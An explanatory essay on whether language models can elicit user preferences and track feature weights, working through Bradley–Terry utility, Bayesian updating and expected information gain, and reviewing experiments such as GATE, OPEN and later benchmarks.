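# Language models as elicitors of user preferences: do they track and use feature weights?

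## What does it mean to elicit preferences and weigh features?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them questions or offering them choices. Market researchers use it to learn which product buyers would choose, health economists use it to learn how patients value different treatments, and engineers use it to build systems that recommend songs, films or articles. Traditionally, a survey designer wrote the questions and a statistical program analyzed the answers. Since 2023, researchers have tried using a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for both tasks. The model talks with the user, then predicts what they would choose or chooses for them. Doing this well requires learning both what the user likes and how much each consideration matters relative to the others.

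Suppose a reader opens a news app for the first time. The model asks what she likes to read, perhaps offers a few pairs of headlines, and after five minutes starts picking articles for her. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran a roughly similar test in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They point out that a plain statement of taste leaves a lot open, since a user who enjoys tennis articles may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve her own serve.

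The app's job has three parts. Asking means choosing the question. Tracking means estimating, from the answers, how strongly each topic affects the reader's choices. Deciding means using that estimate to predict a choice or recommend an article. A model can do one of these well and another badly. It might ask a useful question but misinterpret the answer, or have a fair estimate but keep asking about preferences the reader has already made clear. A model can even score well on deciding without tracking. If most readers like science, it can do so by recommending science articles to everyone, without learning anything about individual readers.

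Li and colleagues divide preference elicitation into two parts. An "elicitation policy" runs the conversation, and a "predictor" uses the finished transcript to predict how the user would respond to something new. Any weighing of features happens inside the predictor and isn't recorded, so tracking the weights is not a separate step. Testing tracking separately requires a quantity that a model could get right or wrong.

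### Features, weights and choices

That quantity is the feature weight. A feature is a property of an option that may affect the choice, such as a flight's price or an article's topic. Suppose the news app uses three features, which record whether an article covers science, politics and celebrities, in that order. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, an article about a new telescope becomes (1, 0, 0), and an article about an actor running for the senate becomes (0, 1, 1). A feature weight is a number for how strongly a feature makes the user favour an option, or disfavour it if the number is negative.

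The simplest way to combine the two lists is linear utility, which multiplies each feature's value by its weight and adds the results. For a reader with weights of 2 on science, 1.2 on politics and 1.1 on celebrity news, the telescope article scores 2 and the actor article scores 1.2 + 1.1 = 2.3. Linear utility can't represent interactions between features, so it doesn't fit a reader who likes politics and likes celebrity news but hates the two together. Real people may depart from it in other ways too.

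People also do not pick the higher-scoring option every time. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for this by turning the difference between two utilities into a probability. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, built their question-asking system OPEN on this form of it:

p(a over b) = σ(θ·φ(a) − θ·φ(b))

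Here a and b are the two options, and p(a over b) is the probability that the user picks a. φ (phi) is the function that turns an option into its list of feature values, so φ of the telescope article is (1, 0, 0). θ (theta) is the user's list of weights. The dot means "multiply item by item and add the results", so θ·φ(a) is the linear utility of a. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any difference in utility to a number between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

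The formula uses only the differences between the options, so a feature that both share cancels out. For example, a choice between two science articles carries no information about the weight on science. The overall size of the weights matters as well as their proportions. The reader above prefers the actor article to the telescope article by 0.3, so she picks it with probability 0.57. If all three of her weights were ten times larger, their proportions would be the same, but the probability would rise to 0.95. The weights therefore reflect both what matters to a person and how consistently the person acts on it. The model is logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features, as noted in the slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*. Any statistics package can fit it to a record of choices.

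### Why a ranking is not enough

Asking the reader to rank the topics by importance would be easier, but such a feature ranking omits how much more one topic matters than another. Suppose Ana has the weights already used, (2, 1.2, 1.1) on science, politics and celebrity news, and Ben has (2, 0.5, 0.1). Both would rank science first, politics second and celebrity news third.

As long as every article covers a single topic, the ranking predicts the likelier choice for both of them. The trouble starts with the actor who runs for the senate. Offer each reader the telescope article or the actor article:

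- For Ana the difference in utility is 2 − (1.2 + 1.1) = −0.3. She picks science with probability 1/(1 + e^0.3) = 1/2.35, or about 0.43.
- For Ben it is 2 − (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.4. He picks science with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)) = 1/1.247, or about 0.80.

A recommender that had only the ranking would have to treat Ana and Ben alike. If it sent both of them the telescope article, it would suit Ben but be wrong about Ana 57 times in 100. The ranking shows that science outweighs politics and that science outweighs celebrity news. It doesn't show whether science outweighs the two together, because that depends on the sum of their weights. Most real options combine features in this way. For example, knowing that a traveler ranks price first, then stops, then time isn't enough to tell whether they would choose a cheap flight with a stopover at an unpleasant hour.

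Health researchers also use choice experiments. In *Features of asthma management*, patients answered nine pairs of choices about their asthma so that researchers could measure how much more important one feature was than another, as well as the features' rank order.

### Learning from an answer

Nobody can observe Ana's weights directly. An app can only hold a set of possible weights, attach a probability to each, and revise the probabilities as answers come in. Bayes' rule gives the revision:

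p(θ | answer) = p(answer | θ) × p(θ) / p(answer)

The prior, p(θ), is the probability of a set of weights before the answer. p(answer | θ) is the probability that a user with those weights would give that answer, which the Bradley–Terry formula gives. Dividing by p(answer), the overall probability of the answer, makes the results add up to 1. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probabilities of the possible weights after the answer.

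Suppose the reader is either Ana or Ben, with equal prior probability. The app offers a choice between the telescope article and the actor article, and the reader picks the actor article. Ana would do that with probability 0.574 and Ben with probability 0.198. Multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.287 and 0.099, which add up to 0.386. The posterior probability that the reader is Ana is therefore 0.287/0.386, or about 0.74, and the probability that the reader is Ben is about 0.26.

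The app now has to choose a recommendation from the next pair of the same kind. Averaging over the two candidates, it expects the reader to pick science with probability 0.74 × 0.43 + 0.26 × 0.80, or about 0.52. So it still recommends science, even though its estimate of who the reader is has changed a lot. The recommendation changes only if the reader chooses the celebrity politician a second time, which raises Ana's probability to 0.89 and lowers the forecast for science to 0.47. A researcher who scored only the recommendations would see no learning after the first answer, even though the tracking had worked correctly.

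Marketing researchers use a cruder update. In the polyhedral method, which *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) describes and extends, the analyst starts with a region containing every possible weight vector, and each choice removes the part that is inconsistent with it. If the app used this method on the two readers, it would rule out Ben after one answer, since his weights favour science. But Ben gives that answer one time in five, so Bayes' rule keeps him as a possibility, though it requires more computation.

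### Which question to ask

Asking well means picking the question whose answer will narrow down the weights most. To make that precise one needs a measure of uncertainty, and the usual one is Shannon entropy. For something with two possible outcomes, of probability p and 1 − p, the entropy in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It equals 1 bit at p = 0.5, where uncertainty is greatest, and 0 when the outcome is certain. The app that gives Ana and Ben equal odds starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about its reader.

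The information gain from an answer is the entropy of the weights before it minus the entropy after it. Since the app must choose a question before it gets the answer, it averages the gain over the possible answers, counting each in proportion to its probability. This average is called the expected information gain, or EIG. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956 as a standard for choosing experiments (*Optimal experimental design*, 2024).

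Computing EIG directly means working out a new posterior for every answer to every candidate question. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use an equivalent form that needs only the probabilities of the answers:

EIG = h(average p) − average of h(p)

The first term measures the uncertainty in the app's prediction of the reader's answer. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain if the app had her weights. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty due to the unknown weights, which is the only part that an answer can remove.

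The app might ask "Science or politics?", where the utility difference is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 for Ana and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for Ben. It might instead ask about the earlier pair, science against politics and celebrity together.

| | "Science or politics?" | "Science, or politics and celebrity together?" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that Ana picks science | σ(0.8) = 0.690 | σ(−0.3) = 0.426 |
| Probability that Ben picks science | σ(1.5) = 0.818 | σ(1.4) = 0.802 |
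| Average of the two probabilities | 0.754 | 0.614 |
| Entropy of that average | 0.805 | 0.962 |
| Entropy of Ana's answer | 0.893 | 0.984 |
| Entropy of Ben's answer | 0.685 | 0.718 |
| Average of the two entropies | 0.789 | 0.851 |
| EIG in bits | 0.016 | 0.11 |

Calculating the gain from the uncertainty left after each answer gives the same result for the bundled question. If the reader picks science (probability 0.614), Ana's posterior probability drops to 0.35 and 0.93 bits of uncertainty remain. If the reader picks the bundle (probability 0.386), Ana's posterior probability rises to 0.74 and 0.82 bits remain. On average, 0.89 of the original 1 bit remains, so the gain is 0.11 bits.

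So the bundled question gives about seven times as much information as "Science or politics?", although most people would think to ask the simpler one. Ana and Ben both prefer science to politics, so their answers to the simpler question differ only in how often each picks politics. The bundled question compares science with a combination of features whose total weight differs between them. Even so, 0.11 bits is only about a ninth of the information needed to tell whether the reader is Ana or Ben, because people with fixed weights still answer inconsistently under this model. Tracking weights therefore takes several questions, and poor ones quickly use up a short conversation.

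According to the Stanford slides, the model should be uncertain about the answer while the person can give a clear one. The model's uncertainty is not enough by itself, because if the app asked about two identical articles, both readers would choose at random. Their answer would be as unpredictable as possible, but the EIG would be zero. Houlsby and colleagues report that methods that seek only unpredictable answers can keep returning to cases where the answers are mostly noise.

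### Who writes the list of features?

None of this mathematics requires a language model. In conjoint analysis, the standard survey method in marketing, respondents choose repeatedly between options whose features vary in a planned way. The method recovers what Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, describes as the implicit weights behind their trade-offs. Most of that work fixes the questions in advance, according to the literature review in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), but some versions adapt the questions to earlier answers. A 2011 version by Dzyabura and Hauser, which *Form + Function* (2019) includes in its comparison of methods, chooses questions by expected information gain.

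The general theory is Bayesian experimental design, which repeatedly chooses the question with the highest expected information gain (EIG) and updates the posterior on the answer. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) note in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that this usually beats a questionnaire fixed in advance, since each question can build on the answers so far. They also warn that the method works only as well as its model matches the way the data arise. If an app's readers do choose by a handful of known features, there are established methods for choosing questions and tracking feature weights, though the computation can be heavy.

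Features are known only after a good deal of work. Someone has to decide what they are, and *Patients' preferences for primary health care*, a review of choice experiments in medicine, found no accurate rules for doing so. Ten of the studies it covered drew their features from the existing literature, eight used interviews, focus groups or similar work, and three consulted experts. The list also has to stay short. Brauner's survey platform allows at most six features because respondents tire quickly beyond that. Someone must then label every item for each feature. A news reader, for example, may care about a story's topic, length and tone, how local it is, and whether she has read five others like it, so every article needs a label for each of these.

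Language models seemed to offer a way to avoid this work. Li and colleagues open their paper with the burden of building a formal model of everything that might influence a user, and propose an open conversation instead. A language model can suggest features nobody thought to list, judge whether an article has them, and ask its questions in ordinary words. Brauner, whose platform offers AI suggestions for features, still insists that researchers check them against theory and knowledge of the subject. A model that works from conversation alone needs no written list, but then there is also no explicit θ and no posterior to inspect. The language model has to do the weighing that Bayes' rule did for Ana and Ben.

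## Can language models elicit preferences by asking questions?

Li and colleagues ran the experiment that started this line of research, published as a preprint in October 2023 and at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model both asks the questions and makes decisions based on the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 questioned a person for five minutes, then read the transcript and predicted how that person would judge a set of new items.

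### How GATE works

Each participant met one of three kinds of question:

- **Made-up examples.** GPT-4 invented an article, a moral situation or an email address, and the person accepted or rejected it. Li and colleagues call this generative active learning.
- **Yes-or-no questions.** GPT-4 asked, for instance, whether the person enjoys articles about health and wellness.
- **Open-ended questions.** GPT-4 asked, for instance, what the person does in their free time and why they like it.

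People could answer even yes-or-no questions at any length. In early trials, Li and colleagues also let people chat freely with the model, but it tended to repeat itself or stray from the task by following up on the latest reply.

Before each question, GPT-4 received a description of the task, the conversation so far and an instruction to write the most informative question it could about something not yet covered. For articles, it was also instructed to prefer breadth to depth. The system did not calculate expected information gain, so whether a question was informative depended on how GPT-4 followed the instruction.

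The experiment covered three domains. In article recommendation, people said whether they would want to read each of 16 newspaper and magazine articles, given the source, the title and a one-paragraph description. In moral reasoning, they judged whether stealing a loaf of bread would be acceptable in each of 28 situations, such as when the thief is hungry or when someone had first stolen the bread from the thief. In email validation, they judged whether each of 54 strings looked like a well-formed email address. Li and colleagues included the email task partly because it measures what people believe more than what they want, and a tutor, for example, needs to find out what a student already knows.

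In all, 388 people took part, most of them through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each person took part in one domain with one method, so each group had between 19 and 31 people.

### What Li and colleagues compared it with

The simplest alternative to an interview is to let people describe their own preferences. One group in each domain had up to five minutes to write a paragraph for GPT-4 to use as its prompt.

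For articles, Li and colleagues also tested two methods based on labelled examples. In supervised learning, people labelled articles drawn at random from a Microsoft collection of 160,000 news stories. In pool-based active learning, a program sorted the stories into 15 clusters by meaning, and people labelled one from each cluster in turn, so the labels covered a wide range of subjects. Li and colleagues had no existing pool of moral situations or email addresses, so they ran neither comparison in those domains.

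GPT-4 made the predictions in every group, so differences in score should come from what each method got people to reveal. However, the active learning program chose stories for variety and did not calculate which answer would narrow down a person's weights. In trials with simulated users, Li and colleagues found that choosing the stories a model was least sure about worked about as well as choosing for variety. They did not compare GATE with a Bayesian experimental design that keeps explicit weights, so the experiment does not show whether a language model's questions are better than those such a design would produce.

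### How they scored the predictions

For each test item, GPT-4 gave a probability that the person would answer yes. The score, p(correct), is the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 gave a probability of 0.8, p(correct) is 0.8 if the person answered yes and 0.2 if they answered no. Li and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for a plain yes or no, but it often gave the same answer for the whole test set.

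They recalculated the score for each minute of the conversation and subtracted a baseline, the score GPT-4 got with no information about the person. The main result is the area under this curve, which is larger for methods that learn quickly. Suppose one method gains 0.10 in the first minute and then stays level, while another gains 0.02 a minute for five minutes. Both end 0.10 above the baseline, but the area is 0.45 for the fast method and 0.25 for the slow one.

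A weakness of p(correct) is that it rewards confidence as well as knowledge. If a model favours the right answer on 12 of the 16 articles and always gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.6, its average p(correct) is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. If a conversation made the model more confident without teaching it anything new about the reader, so that it gave 0.9 to the same answers, the average would rise to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

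The paper also reports AUROC, which avoids this problem. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen item the person accepted than to one the person rejected. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so making them bolder doesn't change it. The general pattern held on AUROC, but the gains were smaller, particularly for open-ended questions, and varied more from person to person. Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's difficulty in giving probabilities that are comparable from one item to the next. Some of the gain in p(correct) may also have come from more confident predictions.

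### What they found in each domain

The published results on the area measure are as follows, with "better" meaning a statistically significant difference at the 0.05 level.

| Domain | GATE compared with no questions | Open-ended questions compared with the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Better for all three kinds of question | Better than written prompts, random labelling and active learning |
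| Stealing bread | Better for all three kinds of question | About the same as written prompts |
| Email addresses | Better only for made-up examples | Better than written prompts |

The article result is the strongest because GATE beat three alternatives there. The email result is weaker than it looks because open-ended questions did significantly better than written prompts but not significantly better than asking nothing. The written prompts slightly lowered GPT-4's score, which made them easier to beat. For example, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk but later accepted one ending in .edu, so GPT-4 would have done better on that address by ignoring the description.

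Li and colleagues were more cautious in the 2023 preprint, where they wrote that GATE's answers were "often more informative" than prompts or labels. They reported that it improved on written prompts in 7 of 10 settings by area under the curve and 6 of 10 by final score. They also highlighted yes-or-no questions, which beat written prompts in every domain, though not significantly for stealing bread. The published paper emphasizes open-ended questions and claims significant wins for them on articles and email. Both versions report the same 388 participants and the same version of GPT-4, so the firmer wording doesn't rest on a larger experiment. The published claims are the ones to use, but they are about the area under the curve. At the end of the five minutes, GATE was generally still ahead, though not always significantly. Its scores rose quickly and then levelled off, so part of its advantage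 came from improving sooner.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on GPT-4. For articles, they used Mixtral, an openly available model, for the questions, the predictions or both, and it did about as well as GPT-4. However, Mixtral tended to fixate on the first interest a person mentioned. After one participant brought up post-apocalyptic fiction, it was still asking about it more than ten questions later. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked how running might build resilience in a post-apocalyptic world.

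When the newer GPT-4o was given the original transcripts, open-ended questions still did significantly better on articles but did worse on email. GPT-4o seemed to take careless answers too literally. One person said that an address needn't have a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted an ordinary address that had one. GPT-4o predicted a rejection, whereas GPT-4 correctly predicted acceptance. GPT-4 may have allowed for a mistake in the person's answer, as a Bayesian would, or relied on what most people think about email addresses, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

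### Effort, influence and simulated people

An interview could predict preferences well but still be too tiring to use. Participants rated each method's mental demand from 1 to 7, and most found GATE no harder than writing a prompt. Made-up examples and yes-or-no questions were the easiest. People who wrote prompts overestimated how much they had covered. After they saw the test items, their average rating of their coverage fell from 5.3 to 3.9 out of 7 for articles, and from 5.4 to 4.8 for the morality of stealing bread. GATE's questions raised points people hadn't considered more often in the moral and email domains than for articles.

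If GPT-4's questions changed people's minds, it might have been predicting preferences it had helped create. Li and colleagues compared how many people said yes to each test item after a GATE interview and after writing a prompt. They found similar proportions and no sign of a shift. But they compared groups rather than the same people before and after, so changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

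People's answers to the test items differed, with an average entropy of 0.77 bits per item. An item has that entropy if about 77% of people give the same answer. Some items divided people far more, and others hardly at all. There was therefore a lot to learn by interviewing people, but a model that knew only the majority answer to each item would already have been right much of the time.

Li and colleagues also replaced the people with GPT-4 playing a persona, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons and learns languages, or a follower of Kant's ethics. Methods that did well with personas also tended to do well with people on articles and email, but not on stealing bread. This supports using personas to screen methods before a human trial, at least in some domains. It doesn't show that a persona answers as any particular person would, and they concluded that personas could not yet replace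 human participants.

### Finding preferences that the user does not mention

One advantage of simulated users is that the experimenter knows what they want. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) used this in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* to test whether models could uncover specific hidden preferences. In their main question-answering task, a simulated user asks for something, such as restaurants to try in Mumbai, and has one to three preferences it will not volunteer, such as avoiding spicy food. The model being tested asks one question per turn for up to ten turns. After each reply it drafts an answer, and a judge decides whether the draft satisfies every hidden preference. If it does, the conversation counts as a success and ends.

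GPT-4o played both the user and the judge. The models under test were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all of them small or old by the standards of 2026. Tsaknakis and colleagues give the range of success as 32% to 98%, which matches the lowest and highest averages across the four models in this task:

| Topic | One preference | Two preferences | Three preferences |
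|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Personal finance | 83% | 76% | 81% |
| Pet ownership | 86% | 76% | 69% |
| Restaurants for travellers | 83% | 44% | 39% |
| Shopping | 62% | 42% | 32% |

Success depended most on the topic. With three preferences, every model succeeded about 90% of the time on medical care, while on shopping the rates ranged from 17% for Qwen to 50% for Claude. Extra preferences usually made the task harder, partly because a model had to satisfy all of them to succeed. A model that satisfied each shopping preference 62% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all three only 24% of the time. The actual rate was 32%, so this effect alone can explain the drop on shopping. On restaurants, the same calculation predicts 57%, but the models succeeded only 39% of the time, so the effect doesn't explain the whole drop there.

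The Mumbai conversations suggest that it might be how long a model stays on one topic. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then the style of restaurant, then dietary restrictions. Qwen also asked about cuisine, but followed up with questions about the regions of India and the dishes of Maharashtra, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question. Mixtral similarly stayed too long on post-apocalyptic fiction.

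The effect of a poor search is easier to see in a version of Twenty Questions, where the model had to identify a hidden object with up to twenty yes-or-no questions, with or without being given its category. GPT-4o-mini found 93% of the fruits when given the category and 20% when not. Claude found 90% and 7%. But GPT-4o-mini did about equally well on animals with and without the category, since models often began by asking whether the object was alive.

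Tsaknakis and colleagues also had models summarize a text for a user with hidden preferences about the summary. When the user could comment on each draft instead of only answering questions, GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patent documents rose from 64% to 100%, and Claude's on Wikipedia articles rose from 67% to 80%. The models could mostly write the right summary once they knew what the user wanted, which suggests that they were weak at asking about it. In the question-answering task, though, the most common mistakes were learning a preference and later neglecting or contradicting it, or applying it only in part. The two findings don't quite conflict, because a user who comments on drafts also reminds the model of any preference it has dropped.

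One reason to doubt the success rates is the judge, GPT-4o. Three Claude models checked its work and, by majority vote, found that it had followed its instructions in 74% of conversations. A conversation ends as a success as soon as the judge gives a pass, so one lenient mistake at any turn is enough to raise the score.

The easiest topic, medical care, raises another difficulty. With three preferences, Mistral succeeded 93% of the time in an average of 2.3 turns, counting each failure as ten turns, so its successful conversations must have taken fewer than two questions on average. Either a single reply often revealed several preferences, or the judge was generous, or Mistral's answers satisfied preferences it had never discovered. Sensible medical advice may well suit most patients, just as science articles suit most readers.

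### Do newer models do better?

Results from 2026 cover much stronger models, but on different tasks, so they can't be compared directly with the older scores. They show that models seldom ask questions unless told to. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, studied 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked information needed for a good answer. The seven models they tested, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11% of such cases. Larger models were not clearly better. GATE's prompt tells the model to ask questions, so its results show what a model can do when instructed, not what a chatbot will do when a user simply asks for a recommendation.

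Zhang and colleagues also found that training can change this. They removed known pieces of information from complete requests and had a simulated user supply each piece only when the model asked about it. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B by comparing alternative questions at the same point in a conversation, favouring those that recovered more of the missing information and led to better final answers. The trained model drew out missing information on over 88% of the vague requests, without asking needless questions about the complete ones.

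Asking more often doesn't help if the user has no answer to give. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) point out that a first-time buyer of hiking boots can't state a preference about tread depth without knowing why it matters. In their benchmark, CoShop, a model talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. The model succeeds if the shopper then picks the item they were meant to want. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received the full preferences at the start and 27.6% when it had to learn them through conversation. In conversation, none of the five frontier models scored above 56% in any of the three catalogues.

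The rules of the simulation produce some of this gap. The simulated shopper starts out aware of only a few preferences. A question is enough to make the shopper aware of a preference about features like price, but other features need an example or a technical explanation. Questions alone can uncover only about a sixth of the relevant features for clothes and a tenth for films. Saracay and colleagues tested this distinction between kinds of feature on 25 people shopping for a sweater, and all of them needed an example or an explanation for at least one of ten features. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. These results support the distinction, but stating a preference when prompted is weak evidence of having one.

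### Why better predictions don't reveal the weights

Li and colleagues say that people struggle to specify what they want partly because of trade-offs, such as how much a reader cares about short articles relative to articles on current events. But their test presents one article at a time. Ana, the news reader from the earlier example, might say yes to articles on science, politics and celebrities alike. A model that had recorded only those three likes would predict all her answers correctly, even if it had no record of her slight preference for the article about the actor running for the senate over the one about the new telescope.

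The later benchmarks have the same gap. In the test by Tsaknakis and colleagues, an answer must satisfy every preference, so the model never has to choose between them. If a diner avoids spicy food, the model can rule out spicy dishes without knowing how much better one would have to be for the diner to accept it. CoShop's shopper looks for the item that best matches the features it knows about, and the score depends on whether it finds the right item. A model could fail because it missed a feature, described an item badly or misjudged what mattered most, and the final choice alone doesn't show which of these happened.

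To test whether a model estimates a user's feature weights, an experimenter needs users whose weights are known and must compare those weights with both the model's estimate and its recommendations.

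## What did the direct test of feature weights find?

The claim that language models handle feature weights badly comes largely from one experiment. In March 2024, Handa and colleagues wrote that models are "still subpar at tracking and using feature weightings to ask informative questions". They had built OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language), which divides the work between GPT-4 and a Bayesian program, and tested different combinations of the two on people choosing news articles. Nobody knows those people's true weights, so any conclusion about weights has to be inferred from differences in how well the combinations predicted their choices.

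### How OPEN works

OPEN first prompts GPT-4 to list ten features, which are topics that may affect which article a person reads. GPT-4 must leave out any topic for which the preference would be obvious and order the list from most to least likely to interest people. The list that participants later saw included politics and current affairs, food and cooking, and education and career development. The prompt describes news readers in general, so the list and its order don't depend on the individual reader.

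OPEN uses the order of the topics to set its prior. For each topic, it draws possible weights from a bell curve centred at zero and multiplies them by 1.2 − 0.12i, where i is the topic's place in the order. Because the curve is centred at zero, OPEN initially assumes that a reader is as likely to dislike a topic as to like it. The multiplier shrinks down the list, so a topic near the top may start with a large positive or negative weight, while one near the bottom starts with a weight close to zero. Handa and colleagues do not say whether i starts at 0 or 1. If it starts at 0, as is common in programming, the multipliers run from 1.2 to 0.12. If it starts at 1, the tenth topic gets a multiplier of 0, and OPEN could never learn that a reader cares about it.

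GPT-4's order is also not quite the right input for the prior, because the prompt asks which topics are most likely to interest people, while the multiplier represents how much readers differ in their interest in a topic. If nearly everyone enjoyed articles about food, the prior should give food a positive weight with little spread, but OPEN would give it a wide spread around zero.

Every question offers two imaginary articles with two topics each. In preliminary tests, Handa and colleagues found that ten topics, with two in each option, gave the best balance between information and mental effort. Ten topics make 45 pairs, which give 990 possible questions. OPEN asks the one with the highest expected information gain. At the start, that question compares two of the four top-ranked topics with the other two, because the weights of these four are the most uncertain. GPT-4 then words the question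 and makes up a headline and a one-sentence description for each article.

OPEN then updates its estimate of the weights. Bayes' rule took a few lines of arithmetic for Ana and Ben, but an exact calculation is impractical with ten weights that can each take any value, so OPEN approximates it with a particle filter. Each particle, which Handa and colleagues call a persona, is one complete guess at the reader's weights. OPEN scores each persona in a large set by how well it explains the latest answer, then replaces the set with a new one that resembles the high scorers.

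Suppose there are three personas and four topics, and the reader picks an article on science and food over one on politics and sport. Each persona's score is the Bradley–Terry probability of that choice, and its share is its score divided by the sum of all three scores.

| | Science | Food | Politics | Sport | Probability of this choice | Share after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | σ(2 − 1) = 0.731 | 0.698 |
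| Persona B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | σ(1 − 2) = 0.269 | 0.257 |
| Persona C | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | σ(−1 − 2) = 0.047 | 0.045 |

Before the answer, each persona had a share of one third, and the average weight on science was 0.33. The new shares raise that average to 2 × 0.698 − 1 × 0.045, or about 1.35, and lower the average weight on politics from 1.33 to 1.05.

If OPEN kept the same personas throughout, one of them would soon have almost the whole share, leaving the program with a single guess. To prevent this, OPEN fits a bell curve to the reweighted personas after each answer and draws a new set from the curve. This loses some information. For example, the choice of science and food suggests that their combined weight is high, but not which of the two is responsible. The formulas in the paper's appendix give the curve a mean and a standard deviation but no term for how two weights vary together,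 so OPEN would lose this link between science and food. As printed, the formulas also average the personas' scores and leave out their weights. This is presumably a misprint, but anyone rebuilding OPEN would need the original code.

To predict a choice between two real articles, OPEN has GPT-4 read each headline and opening and score the article on each of the ten topics. OPEN then weighs the topics outside GPT-4, using the Bradley–Terry model to calculate a probability for each persona, and picks the article with the higher average probability.

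### Six combinations of questions and predictions

Handa and colleagues combined four ways of asking questions with two ways of predicting. The Bayesian predictor was the one just described. The alternative was GPT-4, which read the conversation and guessed. They ran six of the eight possible combinations, with these numbers of participants:

| Questions | Bayesian predictor | GPT-4 as predictor |
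|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, chosen by OPEN and worded by GPT-4 | 44 | 44 |
| Pairwise, written by GPT-4 | 48 | 41 |
| Pairwise, chosen by OPEN and shown as raw feature values | 39 | not run |
| Open-ended, written by GPT-4 | not possible | 39 |

The Bayesian predictor learns only from choices between options with known features, so it had no way to use an open-ended answer.

The participants were native English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs, which were the same for every participant. Handa and colleagues had randomly paired 30 New York Times articles, on subjects from what to cook that week to the fighting in Myanmar. Random pairing doesn't guarantee that a choice tests the weights, since a reader who likes recipes and avoids foreign news will choose the recipes whatever the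 exact weights are.

After each answer, the predictor predicted all 15 choices again. The score is the gain in accuracy since before the first answer, added up over the conversation, much as in the GATE experiment. Unlike GATE's main score, it counts only whether each prediction was right, so more confident predictions don't score higher.

Handa and colleagues present the scores as a bar chart, with no table of values and no significance tests. The error bars show one standard error, a range that normally contains the true average only about two times in three. The paper's discussion makes the order of the main results clear but not the size of the differences.

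### Did GPT-4 track the weights?

The comparison relevant to tracking used OPEN's questions with different predictors, and the Bayesian predictor gained more accuracy than GPT-4. Handa and colleagues conclude that language models are still poor at learning preferences from examples in a conversation, and that a system should keep an explicit record of the user's preferences.

It's unclear whether this comparison used one group of people or two. Handa and colleagues describe the predictions as coming from the same sequence of questions, and both groups have 44 members, which suggests both predictors worked from the same conversations. But they also say they recruited new participants for each test. If the groups were separate, some of the difference could be because one group was easier to predict.

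A more serious problem is that the score measures improvement, and the two predictors start from different places. OPEN's prior treats liking and disliking every topic as equally likely, so its predictions before the first answer are close to chance. GPT-4 can start by guessing which articles most people would prefer. If, to use invented figures, GPT-4 went from 60% to 68% correct while the Bayesian predictor went from 50% to 65%, the Bayesian predictor would have gained almost twice as much, but GPT-4 would still be right more often. The real gap in improvement may have been far too large for a head start to explain. But Handa and colleagues do not report the starting accuracies, so their result does not show whether the Bayesian predictor, which improved more, also predicted better.

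GPT-4 also had a harder task than the Bayesian predictor. Its prompt contained the conversation and the two articles, and asked only for a guess and a probability. GPT-4 therefore had to work out what each article was about, estimate how much the reader cared about each topic and combine the two, without writing out any steps. For the Bayesian predictor, a separate request to GPT-4 had already labelled each article on the ten topics, and a formula did the arithmetic. GPT-4 could have had a reasonable idea of the weights but applied them wrongly, which would be a failure of deciding, not of tracking. The experiment did not give GPT-4 the same labels, which would have made the comparison fairer, or ask it to state the weights, which would have tested tracking more directly.

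The results for open-ended questions also complicate the claim. GPT-4 predicted preferences far better from what people wrote about themselves in answer to open-ended questions than from which of two articles they clicked on, whether OPEN or GPT-4 had chosen the pairs. GPT-4 made the predictions in all three groups, so different starting points are unlikely to explain the difference.

The experiment can't distinguish between two possible explanations. One is that GPT-4 is bad at inferring weights from choices but better at using weights that people more or less state, as when a reader writes "I'll read anything about science but only skim politics." To learn the same thing from clicks, a model has to compare several choices and work out which weights would explain them all. The other explanation is that a written answer covers more topics than a click, and GPT-4 did well by using only what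 people liked, not how much they liked it.

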